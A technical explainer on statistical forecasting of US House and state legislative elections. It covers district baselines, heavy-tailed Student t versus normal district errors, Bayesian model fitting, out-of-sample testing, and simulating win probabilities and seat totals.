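Some forecasters started from the presidential vote alone. MultiState's *Swing Calculator* takes the 2024 presidential margin in each of 7,388 state legislative seats and adds the same swing to every seat up for election. MultiState warns that this method ignores incumbency and unopposed candidates, and that the margins may not fit districts redrawn since 2024. Decision Desk HQ also used the most recent presidential result as its House baseline. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* began with presidential margins, applied a separate swing to each demographic group, and then adjusted for incumbency.

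Others combined presidential and House results. Phillips, in *How the House Forecast Works*, measures each district's presidential vote relative to the national result, weighting 2024 at 75% and 2020 at 25%. Trump won Michigan's 7th District by 1.3 points in 2024 and the country by 1.5, so the district counts as 0.2 points more Democratic than the nation in that year's figures. Phillips also uses the incumbent's last margin, adjusted for new boundaries and moved 2.26 points toward the Democrats to offset the Republicans' national lead in the 2024 House vote.

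Enns, Farah and colleagues (2026), in *A District-Level Forecast of the 2026 U.S. House of Representatives Midterm Elections*, used the past district vote and whether the race was unopposed, along with expert ratings and campaign donations. State Navigate, which forecasts state legislatures, gave legislative results more weight in districts where past margins differed more. This is sensible for seats like Peterson's, where the difference suggests that a single number is not enough. The forecasts also used different polls and error terms, so comparing their overall records would not show which baseline was best.

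### How a wrong baseline shows up

Suppose the true baseline is α_i but the forecaster uses α_i − b_i, which is too low by b_i. Once the national swing is known, the apparent district error is

logit(y_it) − (α_i − b_i) − β_t = b_i + ε_it

The real error ε_it is new at each election, but b_i recurs. Here are the apparent errors, in logits, for two invented districts.

| Election | District A | District B |
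| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Second | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Third | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| Fourth | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Average | +0.30 | 0.00 |

District B's errors look like ordinary noise, but District A almost certainly has the wrong baseline. If the real errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of four would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so an average of 0.30 would be very unlikely.

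A model with fixed baselines and no lasting district effect cannot separate the two cases. The errors are the same sizes in both districts, so they raise the estimate of σ_ε equally, and the forecast for District A at the fifth election is as wrong as before. The inflated σ_ε also makes forecasts less certain for other districts whose baselines are right.

With a lasting effect, the model can learn from the pattern. If such effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the fresh errors one of 0.2, the best estimate of District A's lasting effect is its average error multiplied by

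0.15² / (0.15² + 0.2²/4) = 0.69

or about 0.21 logits. If the original baseline was 47%, the corrected one is 52%, and the favorite changes.

Peterson's victories would be even more surprising to a forecaster who relied on the presidential vote. With no national swing, he needed a district error of at least 0.62 logits to win, which has a probability of about 2% under the error distribution that Kenny and colleagues estimated. If the errors are independent, two such wins in a row have a probability of about one in 2,000. But the same local popularity helped him both times, so after the first win, forecasters should have put the chance of a second above 2%.

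## Choosing the district error: normal or heavy-tailed

Peterson needed a district error of about 0.62 logits to hold his seat. A heavy-tailed distribution gave the 2% chance of an error that large, whereas Gelman and King's normal errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 logits, would give a chance of about one in 1,000. Both distributions can fit ordinary results reasonably well, so the choice between them mostly affects the odds for unusual districts. It also affects close races, though less obviously.

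### The Student t distribution

A normal error with mean zero has one parameter, its standard deviation. A t error has two, the scale σ_ε and the degrees of freedom ν. Its density, the height of the curve at an error of size ε, is

f(ε) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) √(νπ) σ_ε) × (1 + ε²/(νσ_ε²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

The first factor, in which Γ is the gamma function (an extension of factorials to fractions), only makes the area under the curve equal one. The second factor gives the curve its shape. Doubling the scale σ_ε doubles every error. The degrees of freedom, ν, control how quickly the tails fall away. Far from zero, the chance of exceeding a given error is roughly inversely proportional to the error's size raised to the power ν, so with ν = 3, doubling the size divides the chance by about eight. Under a normal distribution, doubling the size from two to four standard deviations divides the chance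 by about 700. As ν rises, the t distribution approaches the normal.

The variance depends on both parameters:

Var(ε) = σ_ε² × ν/(ν−2), for ν > 2

When ν is 2 or less, rare but very large errors make the variance infinite. The model still works because every win probability is well defined. But the standard deviation becomes an unreliable summary of the errors well before ν falls to 2. With a scale of 0.18, it rises from 0.25 at ν = 4 to 0.31 at ν = 3 and 0.40 at ν = 2.5. The typical error hardly changes, with half of all errors falling within 0.133 of zero at ν = 4 and within 0.138 at ν = 3.

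A t distribution has more very large errors than a normal with the same variance, and also more very small ones. Variance is an average of squared errors, so an error of five standard deviations counts 25 times as much as an error of one. With ν = 3, only 1.4% of errors lie beyond three standard deviations, but they account for 40% of the variance. Under a normal, 0.3% of errors lie that far out and account for 3% of the variance. For the two variances to be equal, the remaining t errors have to be smaller. About 82% of t errors fall within one standard deviation of zero, compared with 68% for the normal. The normal has the higher density only for errors between about 0.6 and 2.8 standard deviations from zero.

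### Odds in leaning and safe seats

Kenny and colleagues illustrate their model with Georgia's 12th district, which has a Republican baseline of 56.1%. Suppose there is no national swing, and district errors follow a t distribution with a scale of 0.18 and ν = 3, close to the values they estimated. The Republican loses if the error toward the Democrats exceeds ln(0.561/0.439), or 0.245 logits. That is 1.36 times the scale, so the t distribution gives the Democrat a 13% chance of winning. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.18 × √3 or 0.312, gives the Democrat a 22% chance.

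The table repeats the calculation for safer seats. Its last column uses a narrower normal, chosen so that the range containing half its errors also contains half the t errors.

| Favorite's baseline | Underdog's chance: t, ν = 3 | Normal, standard deviation 0.312 | Normal, standard deviation 0.204 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56.1% | 13.3% | 21.6% | 11.5% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 0.91% | 0.33% | 0.002% |
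| 80% | 0.23% | 0.0004% | under 0.000001% |

If the t distribution is right, the wider normal overstates the underdog's chances in leaning seats and understates them in safe ones. The two distributions give the same chance, just under 2%, at a baseline of about 66%. They are easier to tell apart in leaning seats. Among 100 districts like Georgia's 12th, a forecaster should expect about 13 upsets under the t and 22 under the wider normal. At a baseline of 80%, even the t implies fewer than one upset per 400 contests on average.

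The narrower normal is nearly right at 56.1%, but by 60% it gives the underdog less than half the correct chance of winning, and at 70% it almost rules out an upset. A normal is therefore too cautious in close races only if its variance has been widened to account for the tails.

Ordinary fitting methods tend to produce the wider normal, because they set its variance to the average squared error. Suppose 430 of the 435 House districts have errors with a standard deviation of 0.20 logits, and the other five have errors of 1.5 logits. The standard deviation for the whole House is then 0.26, so five outliers make the forecast less certain in every close race. When ν is 4 or less, the average squared error also settles very slowly as data accumulate, and it can depend heavily on whether the sample includes a few such outliers.

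Ebanks and colleagues likewise argue that because the normal nearly rules out big surprises, it also gets the concentration of results around the prediction wrong. They measure concentration as the chance that a district with an expected vote of 50% finishes between 45% and 55%. For the district error alone, that chance is 65% under the t distribution in the table and 48% under the wider normal. In a supplementary appendix, they report that a normal error on the logit scale could match neither the concentration they estimated nor the frequency of surprises.

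*How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress*, however, reports that the standard normal model was overconfident about which races would be competitive, a failure more like the narrower normal's than simple excess caution. The standard model also lacks a random national swing and uses vote shares instead of logits, so we cannot isolate the effect of the tails from its record.

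### Scandals, withdrawals and Texas's 22nd district

We have a political reason to expect many small errors and a few huge ones. In most districts in most years, both parties nominate fairly typical candidates and the result is close to what the baseline and the national swing imply. Occasionally, a scandal breaks, a nominee withdraws too late to be replaced, or a candidate like Peterson builds a following that has little to do with party. These events can move a district's result by far more than an ordinary campaign does.

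According to *House of Commons elections*, a worked example of the method, Katz and King noted in 1999 that the log-odds of party support across British constituencies had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and they used a t distribution for several parties at once. But those tails were in the vote itself, and lopsided constituencies can produce them even when district errors are normal.

Tom DeLay's old seat in Texas, an example from Ebanks and colleagues, shows how large such an error might be. They give his typical margin as 35 points, which is 67.5% of the two-party vote. The Republican write-in candidate lost by eight points in 2006, with about 46%, so the party's vote fell by 0.89 logits. If the national swing toward the Democrats that year accounted for 0.2 of that, the district error was about 0.69 logits.

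A t error with a scale of 0.18 and ν = 3 is at least that large, in that direction, 1.6% of the time. The wider normal gives a similar 1.3%, because an error of this size is close to where the two distributions agree. Only the narrower normal makes such an error very rare, at about one in 2,800. Ebanks and colleagues' claim that normal errors would almost never produce such a miss therefore depends on a fairly small standard deviation.

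The size of the error also depends on the baseline. DeLay won his last election, in 2004, by about 55% to 41%, a much smaller margin than 35 points. With that result as the baseline and the same 0.2 for the national swing, the district error in 2006 was only about 0.25 logits, which is unremarkable under any of the three distributions. Texas's 22nd is a good example of the kind of event that produces large errors, but it's weak evidence of how large they get.

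### Gelman's check on state results

Andrew Gelman, who wrote the 1990 model with King, later helped build *The Economist*'s forecast of the 2020 presidential election, which had normal errors on the logit scale. In October 2020, his colleague Elliott Morris fitted the model retroactively to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections and compared its predictions with 150 state results. Gelman (2020) reported in *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* that nearly 10% of the results fell outside the 95% intervals, about twice the expected share. A couple were three or four standard deviations from the prediction. In three states, the Democratic share was so low that each such result should occur only about once in 6,000 predictions.

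To allow for heavy tails, Gelman replaced the normal errors with t errors with 4 degrees of freedom and refit the model. Coverage improved only slightly. He still preferred the t because strange things occasionally happen in elections, a reason that did not come from the test. He also warned against choosing a model from so few results.

A reader who signed as "fogpine" ran the published code and posted further checks. Early checks suggested that a t distribution with 3.5 degrees of freedom largely fixed the problem in the tails. Then fogpine found that an outdated version of R had distorted the results. In the corrected run, events with a 1% chance under the normal model happened 7% of the time, so the model was still overconfident, but switching to the t distribution reduced the overconfidence less than it had in the early checks.

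Gelman told fogpine that anyone who switches from normal to t errors should also change the scale. His follow-up, *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, shows why. Joe Biden's forecast lead in the national vote was then about three standard deviations, which gives him a 99.9% chance of winning it under a normal distribution and 98% under a t with 4 degrees of freedom. But that calculation sets the t's scale equal to the normal's standard deviation, which makes the t wider overall. If the two have equal standard deviations, the t gives 99.3%, so most of the apparent effect of heavy tails comes from the extra width.

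Gelman's check is a good reason not to assume that t errors will repair bad coverage. It is much weaker evidence about legislative districts, because the main political reason for heavy-tailed district errors is largely absent from the presidential elections he used. The same presidential candidates run in every state, so a local scandal or a late withdrawal cannot upset a single state as it can a district. Most states also contain several districts, whose peculiarities partly cancel. And the model used polls, which often reflected whatever was unusual about a state before election day.

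Presidential and House elections also differ in how much data they provide. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out that 95% intervals for presidential elections rest on assumptions about the tails that past results cannot directly check. An event with a one-in-20 chance should occur about once in 80 years of presidential elections, and forecast errors tend to be correlated across states in the same election. House elections supply thousands of district results, which still share national swings but contain far more information about local surprises.

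Gelman and colleagues also point out that adding independent heavy-tailed errors to a model lowers the correlations between places, and this applies to districts too. In the earlier example of a 40-seat legislature, the correlation between any two districts was 0.2. Replacing the normal district errors with the t errors in the table lowers it to 0.09, because the district variance is more than twice as large. Enlarging the national swing to restore the old correlation would be a mistake, because most of the added variance comes from a few extreme districts and the typical pair still moves together about as much as before.

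### Other sources of heavy tails

A commenter on Gelman's post, "Mj", objected that the tails were not the problem, because almost all the badly missed states had few polls. Hawaii had three in the last month of the 2008 campaign and none in the last month of 2012, while the median state in 2016 had 21. Yet the model's intervals were about as wide in sparsely polled states as in heavily polled ones, although Fogpine replied that on the logit scale they did narrow somewhat with more polling. If the true errors are larger in some states than in others, a model with one standard deviation for all of them will produce too many extreme misses, even if every error is normal. In his follow-up, Gelman accepted that either short tails or overly narrow intervals in uncompetitive states could explain the misses.

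Unequal variances can reproduce a t distribution exactly. Give each district a normal error with its own variance v_it, and draw the variances so that

νσ_ε² / v_it ~ χ²_ν

where χ²_ν is the chi-squared distribution, the sum of ν squared draws from a standard normal. The errors for all the districts together then follow a t distribution with scale σ_ε and ν degrees of freedom. A t error is thus a normal error with an unknown, varying standard deviation.

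The resemblance can be close even if the variances don't follow this formula. Suppose nine districts in ten have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, and the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.6. Across all districts, the underdog's average chance is 13.3% at a baseline of 56.1%, 0.8% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%. The first two figures are almost the same as those for the t. In 1,000 contests at a baseline of 70%, the t would produce about nine upsets and this combination about eight, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

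A forecaster who knows which districts are volatile can do much better than one who uses the same normal or t distribution for every district. At a baseline of 70%, the underdog has a chance of about 8% in a volatile district and about 0.001% in an ordinary one. The t distribution gives both underdogs 0.9%. Those odds would be well calibrated over all the districts, but they would hide a difference that matters to anyone deciding where to campaign.

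Repeated elections can help identify such districts. If volatility is a lasting feature of a district, its errors will be repeatedly large, but not always in the same direction. With independent t errors, a district that had a huge error in the last election is no more likely than any other to have one in the next. Distinguishing the two patterns requires several elections under the same boundaries, and a redistricting decade has at most five.

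Volatility can also be temporary. In a mixture model, each district has a small chance in every election of entering an "unusual" state, where its error is drawn from a much wider distribution. This fits the story about scandals better than permanent differences do, and the arithmetic for a single election is identical. Ebanks and colleagues tried mixtures and found them heavily dependent on modeling choices, difficult to compute and poorly identified, meaning that the data could not determine their parameters. In the example above, a t and a two-part mixture give nearly the same odds, so two slightly different mixtures will be even harder to distinguish. A t distribution captures much of the same behavior with a single extra parameter, ν.

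Missing covariates can also make district errors look heavy-tailed. Suppose a party loses 0.7 logits whenever its nominee is under indictment, and this happens in one district in 50. Without a covariate for indictments, those districts will look like extreme draws from the error distribution, and because either party's nominee can be indicted, they will appear in both tails, much as in a t distribution. Adding the covariate would move the predictions in those districts, whereas a heavy-tailed error only makes a miss less surprising. Texas's 22nd was partly a case of this kind. Forecasters knew before election day that DeLay was off the ballot, so they could have lowered the Republican estimate for that district without changing the error distribution.

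Wrong baselines and fixed vote shares for uncontested seats can also thicken the tails. So does combining calm and volatile years, even if each year's errors are normal. Kenny and colleagues report no evidence that the variance depends on the size of the national swing, but some districts may still be more volatile than others.

LogisTiCC allows for several of these sources at once, yet its estimated ν never exceeds about 6, which Ebanks and colleagues consider far from normal. *Resistant*, a textbook example fitted to House elections from 1956 to 1994 with incumbency and the previous vote as covariates, gives a similar value of about 6.4, though the software warned of problems with the fit. Kenny and colleagues' model has no such covariates, and its ν is just under 3. This difference would be expected if covariates explain some but not all of the extreme results. But the comparison is only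 suggestive, because the three models cover different periods and the textbook example uses percentage points instead of logits.

Ebanks and colleagues also tried t errors on the vote share itself, but these lacked the flexibility and asymmetry that the logit scale provides in the tails. The Beta distribution, which keeps shares between 0 and 1 without a transformation, was not concentrated enough in the center and had the wrong tails. The t on the logit scale worked best, but without a shared national swing and stable coefficients, the model was still badly overconfident about the House as a whole.

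A forecast can use both heavy tails and unequal variances. For its 2026 forecast, FiftyPlusOne, a polling and forecasting site, estimates what polls would show in House districts that have none. It gives those districts an additional error of about nine points on the margin between the parties to account for the lack of polls. That error has heavy tails to allow for occasional much larger misses in districts that nobody can identify in advance.

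## Fitting the model to past elections

The scale of 0.18 and the ν near 3 in the last section's examples come from Kenny and colleagues, who fitted their model to US House elections since 1976. Such a fit splits each past result into a district effect, a year effect, and a remainder. A forecaster who has baselines for the coming election from another source needs only σ_β, σ_ε and ν from the fit.

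### From a table of results to three numbers

Kenny and colleagues took the results of the 23 House elections from 1976 to 2020 and kept the races with exactly one candidate from each party. They gave each district a new label in each redistricting decade, so Washington's 7th District, for example, has one baseline for the five elections from 2012 to 2020 and another for the decade before.

This grouping fails when a state changes its map partway through a decade. Pennsylvania voted under new, renumbered districts in 2018, so its 7th District did not have the same voters as in 2016. If the old and new 7th Districts share a baseline, the change in voters looks like a pair of large district errors. An analyst can avoid this by giving a district a new label whenever its boundaries change.

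The next step is to estimate the district, year and district-year effects together. An invented example with three districts, in logits, shows the idea.

| District | First election | Second election | Third election | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Average | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

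The row averages are the baselines and the column averages are the national swings. Subtracting both from a district's result leaves the district error. District B's error in the first election is 0.00 − 0.00 − 0.10, or −0.10.

Simple averages work badly on real results. Many cells are empty because parties leave seats uncontested, and one freak result can distort a district's average. Each baseline also includes some of the error in the results used to calculate it, which makes the variance of the remainders about a fifth too small when there are five elections per district.

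Kenny and colleagues therefore treat the baselines and swings as random effects, which are draws from distributions whose spreads the fit estimates at the same time. They used brms, a package for the statistical language R. In its notation, the core of the model takes one line:

logit_y ~ 1 + (1 | district_decade) + (1 | year), family = student

The first 1 is the overall average, the terms in parentheses are α_i and β_t, and the last part gives the remainder a t distribution.

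The method is Bayesian, so the analyst must choose a prior for each parameter, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data. For the overall average and the scales, Kenny and colleagues chose a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5 logits, which is wide enough that it hardly constrains a national swing of a few tenths of a logit. For ν they chose a gamma distribution with a mean of 20, which gives values below 3 a probability of less than 4%, so the heavy tails in their results come from the election data rather than the prior.

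Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior, the distribution of plausible values after the fit. The software samples it using several long chains of random draws, and the analyst must check that the chains converged on the same answer. The usual measure, R-hat, compares the variation between and within chains, and should be very close to 1. Ebanks and colleagues, who also used brms, ran five chains with a warm-up of 5,000 steps and drew 50,000 samples. They report an R-hat of 1 for every parameter and no divergent transitions, which are signs that the sampler may have missed part of the posterior.

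### The estimates in percentage points

These are the three estimates from Kenny and colleagues' fit, with their approximate meaning in a district that would otherwise be tied.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ_ε | 0.180 | 0.003 | 4.5 points |
| σ_β | 0.117 | 0.021 | 2.9 points |
| ν | 2.896 | 0.128 | about 11% of district errors exceed 10 points |

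The national swing is normally distributed, so it should be within 2.9 points of its average in about two elections out of three. σ_ε is a scale parameter, not a standard deviation, so the two-thirds rule doesn't apply to it. Half of all district errors are smaller than about 3.4 points, and about 2% are larger than 20.

Relative to its size, the estimate of σ_β is about ten times as uncertain as that of σ_ε. The standard error is 18% of the estimate for σ_β (the swing) and less than 2% for σ_ε (the district error).

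Each race supplies one district error, so 23 elections would supply nearly 6,000 if the 255 usable races in 2018 were typical. But all the races in an election share one national swing, so the analyst has only 23 swings from which to estimate how much swings vary. Adding more districts would not help, because a few hundred are already enough to measure each year's swing to within about 0.01 logits.

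The standard error of a standard deviation estimated from n normal draws is about σ/√(2n). For 23 swings, that is 0.117/√46, or 0.017, not far from the reported 0.021. Halving the standard error would take four times as many elections, or 92, which would span 184 years.

The problem is worse with fewer elections. *Unified District Model* (2025) describes a related model that PlanScore, a website for evaluating redistricting plans, uses to predict votes in new districts. The model was fitted in brms to elections from 2011 to 2024, a period with only seven regular House elections. The estimated standard deviation of the shift between elections is three percentage points, with a 95% interval of one to six. A forecaster who used the low end would consider a five-point national swing nearly impossible, while one who used the high end would expect a swing at least that large in about two elections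 out of five.

### Plugging in medians

In their predictions, Kenny and colleagues fix each of the three parameters at its posterior median. The alternative is to draw a new set of parameters from the posterior for each simulated election, so σ_β might be 0.09 in one simulation and 0.15 in another. PlanScore does this with 1,000 draws, and Ebanks and colleagues recommend it.

Allowing for the uncertainty in σ_β makes little difference to the forecast for a single district. In Georgia's 12th, it changes the Democrat's chances by about a tenth of a percentage point, because the district error is larger than the swing and the fit estimates it much more precisely.

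Fixing σ_β at its median of 0.117 understates the chance of a landslide. With that value, a national swing of at least 0.3 logits (about 7.4 points) in either direction has a probability of 1.0%. If σ_β is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.021, the probability is about 1.5%, because large values of σ_β raise the probability more than small values lower it. This barely affects average seat totals under different maps, which Kenny and colleagues mostly wanted. But a forecaster who used the median would understate the odds of a party winning 260 seats.

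### How LogisTiCC estimates more from less

LogisTiCC's 3,567 parameters include the coefficients on its covariates, the lasting district effects and the missing votes in uncontested races. Ebanks and colleagues fit one redistricting decade at a time and drop its first election because it has no previous result within the same boundaries. That usually leaves four elections and about 1,500 races, and a run takes about twenty minutes on their server.

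The fit pulls each year's coefficients toward their average for the decade. Suppose the incumbency advantage averages two points over a decade and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one point. In one election, an estimate from that year's data alone is six points, with a standard error of two. That estimate gets a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²), or 0.2, so the best estimate moves only from 2 to 2.8 points. If the standard error were half a point, the weight would be 0.8 and the best estimate 5.2 points. Ebanks and colleagues also considered letting the coefficients follow a linear trend or drift from one election to the next, but found no evidence for either in their data.

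Their priors are also wide, with an exponential distribution (mean 5 logits) for the scales and a gamma distribution (mean 6) for ν. They report that small changes to the priors have little effect because a decade has so many races, but they warn that this may not hold in small legislatures. The warning should also apply to σ_β in the House, where the prior can matter a good deal because a decade's 1,500 races contain only four national swings. With four swings and a nearly flat prior, the posterior median of σ_β is about 30% larger than the typical size of the swings.

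Ebanks and colleagues estimate σ_β at 0.2 logits, or five percentage points when the vote is near 50%, and σ_γ, the standard deviation of the lasting district effect, at 0.036. They found the ratio of the two, 5.6, largely stable over time, and *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* repeats the figure. They conclude that national events are more than five times as consequential as all the individual district campaigns together.

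That conclusion goes too far because the ratio leaves out the district error ε_it, which includes the effect of a scandal or an unusually good campaign in a single year. In Kenny and colleagues' fit, the scale of that error is about 1.5 times σ_β.

### Why the two fits disagree

LogisTiCC's σ_β of 0.2 is much larger than Kenny and colleagues' 0.117. Most of the difference is probably due to the models' different definitions of a swing.

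In Kenny and colleagues' fit, β_t measures how far a year was from the average of many years. LogisTiCC starts from the previous election, which had a swing of its own. If the coefficient on the previous vote is 0.8, the movement still to be explained is roughly β_t − 0.8β_(t−1) in Kenny and colleagues' terms. For independent swings, its standard deviation is

0.117 × √(1 + 0.8²) = 0.150

Increasing this by 30%, to account for estimating the spread from only four elections, gives 0.195. The close match with 0.2 is partly luck, because LogisTiCC's data go back to 1954 and its covariates remove some national movement, such as the midterm penalty. But the calculation shows that the two estimates need not conflict, and why nobody should use one model's σ_β in the other.

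The same reasoning applies to district errors. The previous vote includes that election's surprise, so LogisTiCC's error combines parts of two surprises. This combination is more spread out and looks somewhat closer to a normal distribution, which would raise both σ_ε and ν. Kenny and colleagues' errors are also smaller because their baselines are fitted to the whole decade, including later elections. The two teams treat uncontested seats differently as well.

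Neither estimate suits a model that centers the swing on polls, because election results alone don't show how far off polls tend to be. FiftyPlusOne comes closer to what such a model needs by calibrating its 2026 forecast to the errors that similar states and districts have shared in the past.

### Errors that change over the decades

Kenny and colleagues use one σ_ε and one ν for the whole period since 1976. In LogisTiCC both can change, and Ebanks and colleagues found that both were low in the 1950s and 1960s, higher from the 1970s to the 1990s, and low again in the 2000s and 2010s. At its peak, ν was about 6.

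The two changes partly offset each other, since a larger scale makes big errors more common and a higher ν makes them rarer. In the middle decades, House candidates of all kinds ran well ahead of or behind their parties, so moderately large errors were routine. In the calmer decades, most district results were close to their predictions, and the few that weren't were outliers.

Ebanks and colleagues estimate that an evenly matched district had about a 60% chance of finishing between 45% and 55% of the vote in the 1950s and the 2010s, and about 40% from the 1970s to the 1990s. If the district error alone produced that spread, its scale would be about 0.21 logits in the calm decades, with ν = 3, and 0.36 in the volatile ones, with ν = 6. These values roughly match the range of the estimates that Ebanks and colleagues plot. With no national swing, the underdog in a district where the favorite's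 baseline is 56.1% would then have a 16% chance of winning in a calm decade and 26% in a volatile one.

A constant error is therefore a compromise between eras. Kenny and colleagues defend their long period by noting that national swings show no sign of having grown or shrunk since 1976. This is a good reason to estimate σ_β from all 23 elections, but it doesn't show that the district error was constant.

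Estimating σ_β takes a longer history of elections than estimating σ_ε. A single decade with 1,500 races should give σ_ε a standard error of about 0.006, or 3% of its value, so a forecaster can discard the 1980s and still estimate it precisely. The same decade would give σ_β a standard error of about a third of its value. It therefore makes sense to estimate the swing from a long history and the district error from recent elections. In brms, an analyst can do both in one fit by letting σ_ε differ by decade.

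Fitting a model to old elections can also produce misleading coefficients. In LogisTiCC, the coefficient on the previous vote is between 0.8 and 0.95 in the early and late periods and much lower in the middle. A model trained mainly on the 1980s would greatly overestimate how far today's safe seats move toward 50%.

The main published fits use elections only up to 2020. In 2025, Jasny and colleagues applied Kenny and colleagues' model to the maps of two decades, and they refer readers to the 2023 article for its description. *Unexpected Partisan Unity Among Congressional Leaders and Legislators* (Ebanks 2024), a dissertation with a chapter on LogisTiCC, uses House data up to 2022. PlanScore's related model includes 2024.

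The delay matters little for the national swing. Adding 2022 and 2024 would lower Kenny and colleagues' σ_β from 0.117 to about 0.112 if neither year had any swing, and raise it to about 0.126 if both had swings of 0.2 logits. The district error could change more if the current decade differs from earlier ones. Kenny and colleagues' data and code are on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can add the new results and refit the model.

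### Holding out whole elections

Before using the fitted model, the forecaster should test it on results left out of the fit. A common method in statistics, which gives misleadingly good results for elections, is to set aside a random tenth of the observations, fit the model to the rest, and predict the missing tenth.

Suppose the analyst sets aside 40 random districts from 2010. The other districts are enough to estimate that year's national swing to within about 0.01 logits, or a quarter of a point. Before the election, a forecaster using only the model would have been uncertain about the swing by 2.9 points. This test checks the district error reasonably well, but because the swing is already almost known, a model with a badly wrong σ_β could pass easily and then fail in the next wave election.

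The analyst should hold out all the races in an election and predict them together. A one-step-ahead test fits the model only to earlier elections, as a real forecast would. A leave-one-out test also uses later elections, which adds data but includes information no forecaster could have had. Ebanks and colleagues predict one step ahead where they can and leave one election out otherwise. Where they could run both tests, they never found a material difference. Each held-out election needs a new fit, so at twenty minutes per fit, one pass through their 27 test elections takes about nine hours.

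Kenny and colleagues' check of their model on the 2018 election is less strict. They acknowledge that they used 2018 to fit the three parameters, although one election in 23 can't have changed them much. The baselines are a more serious problem because they include the 2020 presidential vote, which hadn't happened yet. A stricter test would refit the model to the elections before 2018 and use only the 2012 and 2016 presidential votes for the baselines.

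## From the fitted model to win probabilities and seat counts

Fitting the model shows how much national swings and district errors have varied in the past. To turn that into odds for a coming election, the forecaster simulates the election many times, drawing a new national swing and new district errors each time.

### Simulating an election

The forecaster starts with a baseline α_i for each district and values for σ_β, σ_ε and ν. The simulation then runs as follows:

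1. Draw one national swing, β, from its normal distribution.
2. Draw a separate error, ε_i, for each district from the t distribution.
3. Add α_i + β + ε_i in each district. The party wins the seat if the sum is above zero.
4. Record the winner of each district and count the party's seats.
5. Go back to step 1 and repeat, usually tens of thousands of times.

Here are two simulated elections in an invented legislature with three districts, in logits.

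| District | Baseline | Swing −0.15: error, total | Swing +0.09: error, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.25 | +0.08, +0.18 (won) | −0.41, −0.07 (lost) |
| B | +0.05 | −0.03, −0.13 (lost) | +0.12, +0.26 (won) |
| C | −0.30 | +0.10, −0.35 (lost) | +0.02, −0.19 (lost) |

The party wins one seat each time. In the second election it loses its safest district, despite a good national year, because of a large local error.

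A party's win probability in a district is the share of simulated elections in which it wins that district. Its chance of a House majority is the share in which it wins at least 218 seats. Both are calculated from the same simulations. FiftyPlusOne ran 40,000 simulations for each update of its 2026 forecast, as did Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's site. With that many simulations, a probability near 50% varies by about a quarter of a percentage point from one set to the next by chance alone.

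Each simulated election needs a single draw of the swing, applied to every district, because this shared swing is the model's only source of correlation between districts. If each district had a separate draw, its win probability would stay the same, but the simulations would almost never produce a landslide. FiftyPlusOne warns that a model with independent districts makes a 40-seat swing look essentially impossible, although one happens every decade or so.

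### Georgia's 12th district

A forecaster can find a single district's win probability without simulating. Georgia's 12th has a Republican baseline of 56.1%, or 0.245 logits. Kenny and colleagues report an 83% chance of a Republican win there when the national swing is unknown, and a 59% chance if the country is known to have moved 0.2 logits (about five points) toward the Democrats.

After the shift, the Republican lead is 0.245 − 0.2 = 0.045 logits, a quarter of the error's scale of 0.18. If the error follows a t-distribution with ν = 3, the Republicans stay ahead 59% of the time.

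The 83% is an average over all possible swings:

Pr(win) = E[F(α_i + β)]

F(x) is the probability that the district error is not large enough to overturn a lead of x, and E means the average over the distribution of β. No simple formula gives this average, but two values of β are enough to approximate it well. The approximation uses a swing of one σ_β, or 0.117 logits, in each direction and weights the two equally. The Republicans lead by 0.362 logits and win 93.1% of the time if the swing favors them, and lead by 0.128 logits and win 73.6% of the time if it favors the Democrats. Averaging the two gives a Republican win probability of about 83.4%.

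That is lower than the 87% chance the Republicans have with no swing. A bad year lowers their chance by 13 percentage points, while an equally good year raises it by only six, because a party that is already ahead has less to gain. Uncertainty about the swing therefore pulls every favorite's chances toward 50%.

The two-point calculation is the simplest useful case of Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a method that replaces a normal distribution with a few carefully chosen points and weights. Two points give the exact average of any polynomial up to the third degree, and six points do so up to the eleventh. Kenny and colleagues use six. For Georgia's 12th, the calculation looks like this:

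| Size of swing (logits) | Weight in each direction | Republicans win if it favors them | Republicans win if it favors Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.072 | 40.9% | 91.2% | 79.6% |
| 0.221 | 8.9% | 95.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.389 | 0.3% | 98.1% | 24.1% |

The weighted average is 83.5%, almost the same as with two points.

Kenny and colleagues had a practical reason to avoid random draws. They needed expected seats for the real map and 5,000 alternatives in every state, and could run only a few hundred simulated elections for each map. If the national seat total has a standard deviation of 23, an average over 300 simulations has a standard error of 1.3 seats. They were trying to measure a net Republican gain from gerrymandering of only about 2.3 seats. Quadrature needs six calculations per district and adds no random noise.

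### Expected seats and their spread

The expected number of seats is the sum of the win probabilities. A district with an 83% chance contributes 0.83 of a seat, and Kenny and colleagues note that one with a baseline of 50.01% counts as essentially half a seat for each party. This holds even though the districts share a swing, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

The spread is another matter. A win probability of 83% does not show whether the other 17% comes from local accidents or from bad national years, and that makes a great difference to the total. The variance of the seat total, S, has two parts:

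Var(S) = Var(E[S | β]) + E[Var(S | β)]

The first part of the variance in the seat count comes from the national swing. It is the variance of the expected number of seats, E[S | β], across possible swings. The second part is the variance that remains once the swing is known, averaged over the possible swings. Because the district errors are independent, the remaining variance at a given swing is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over all districts, where p_i is the probability of winning district i at that swing.

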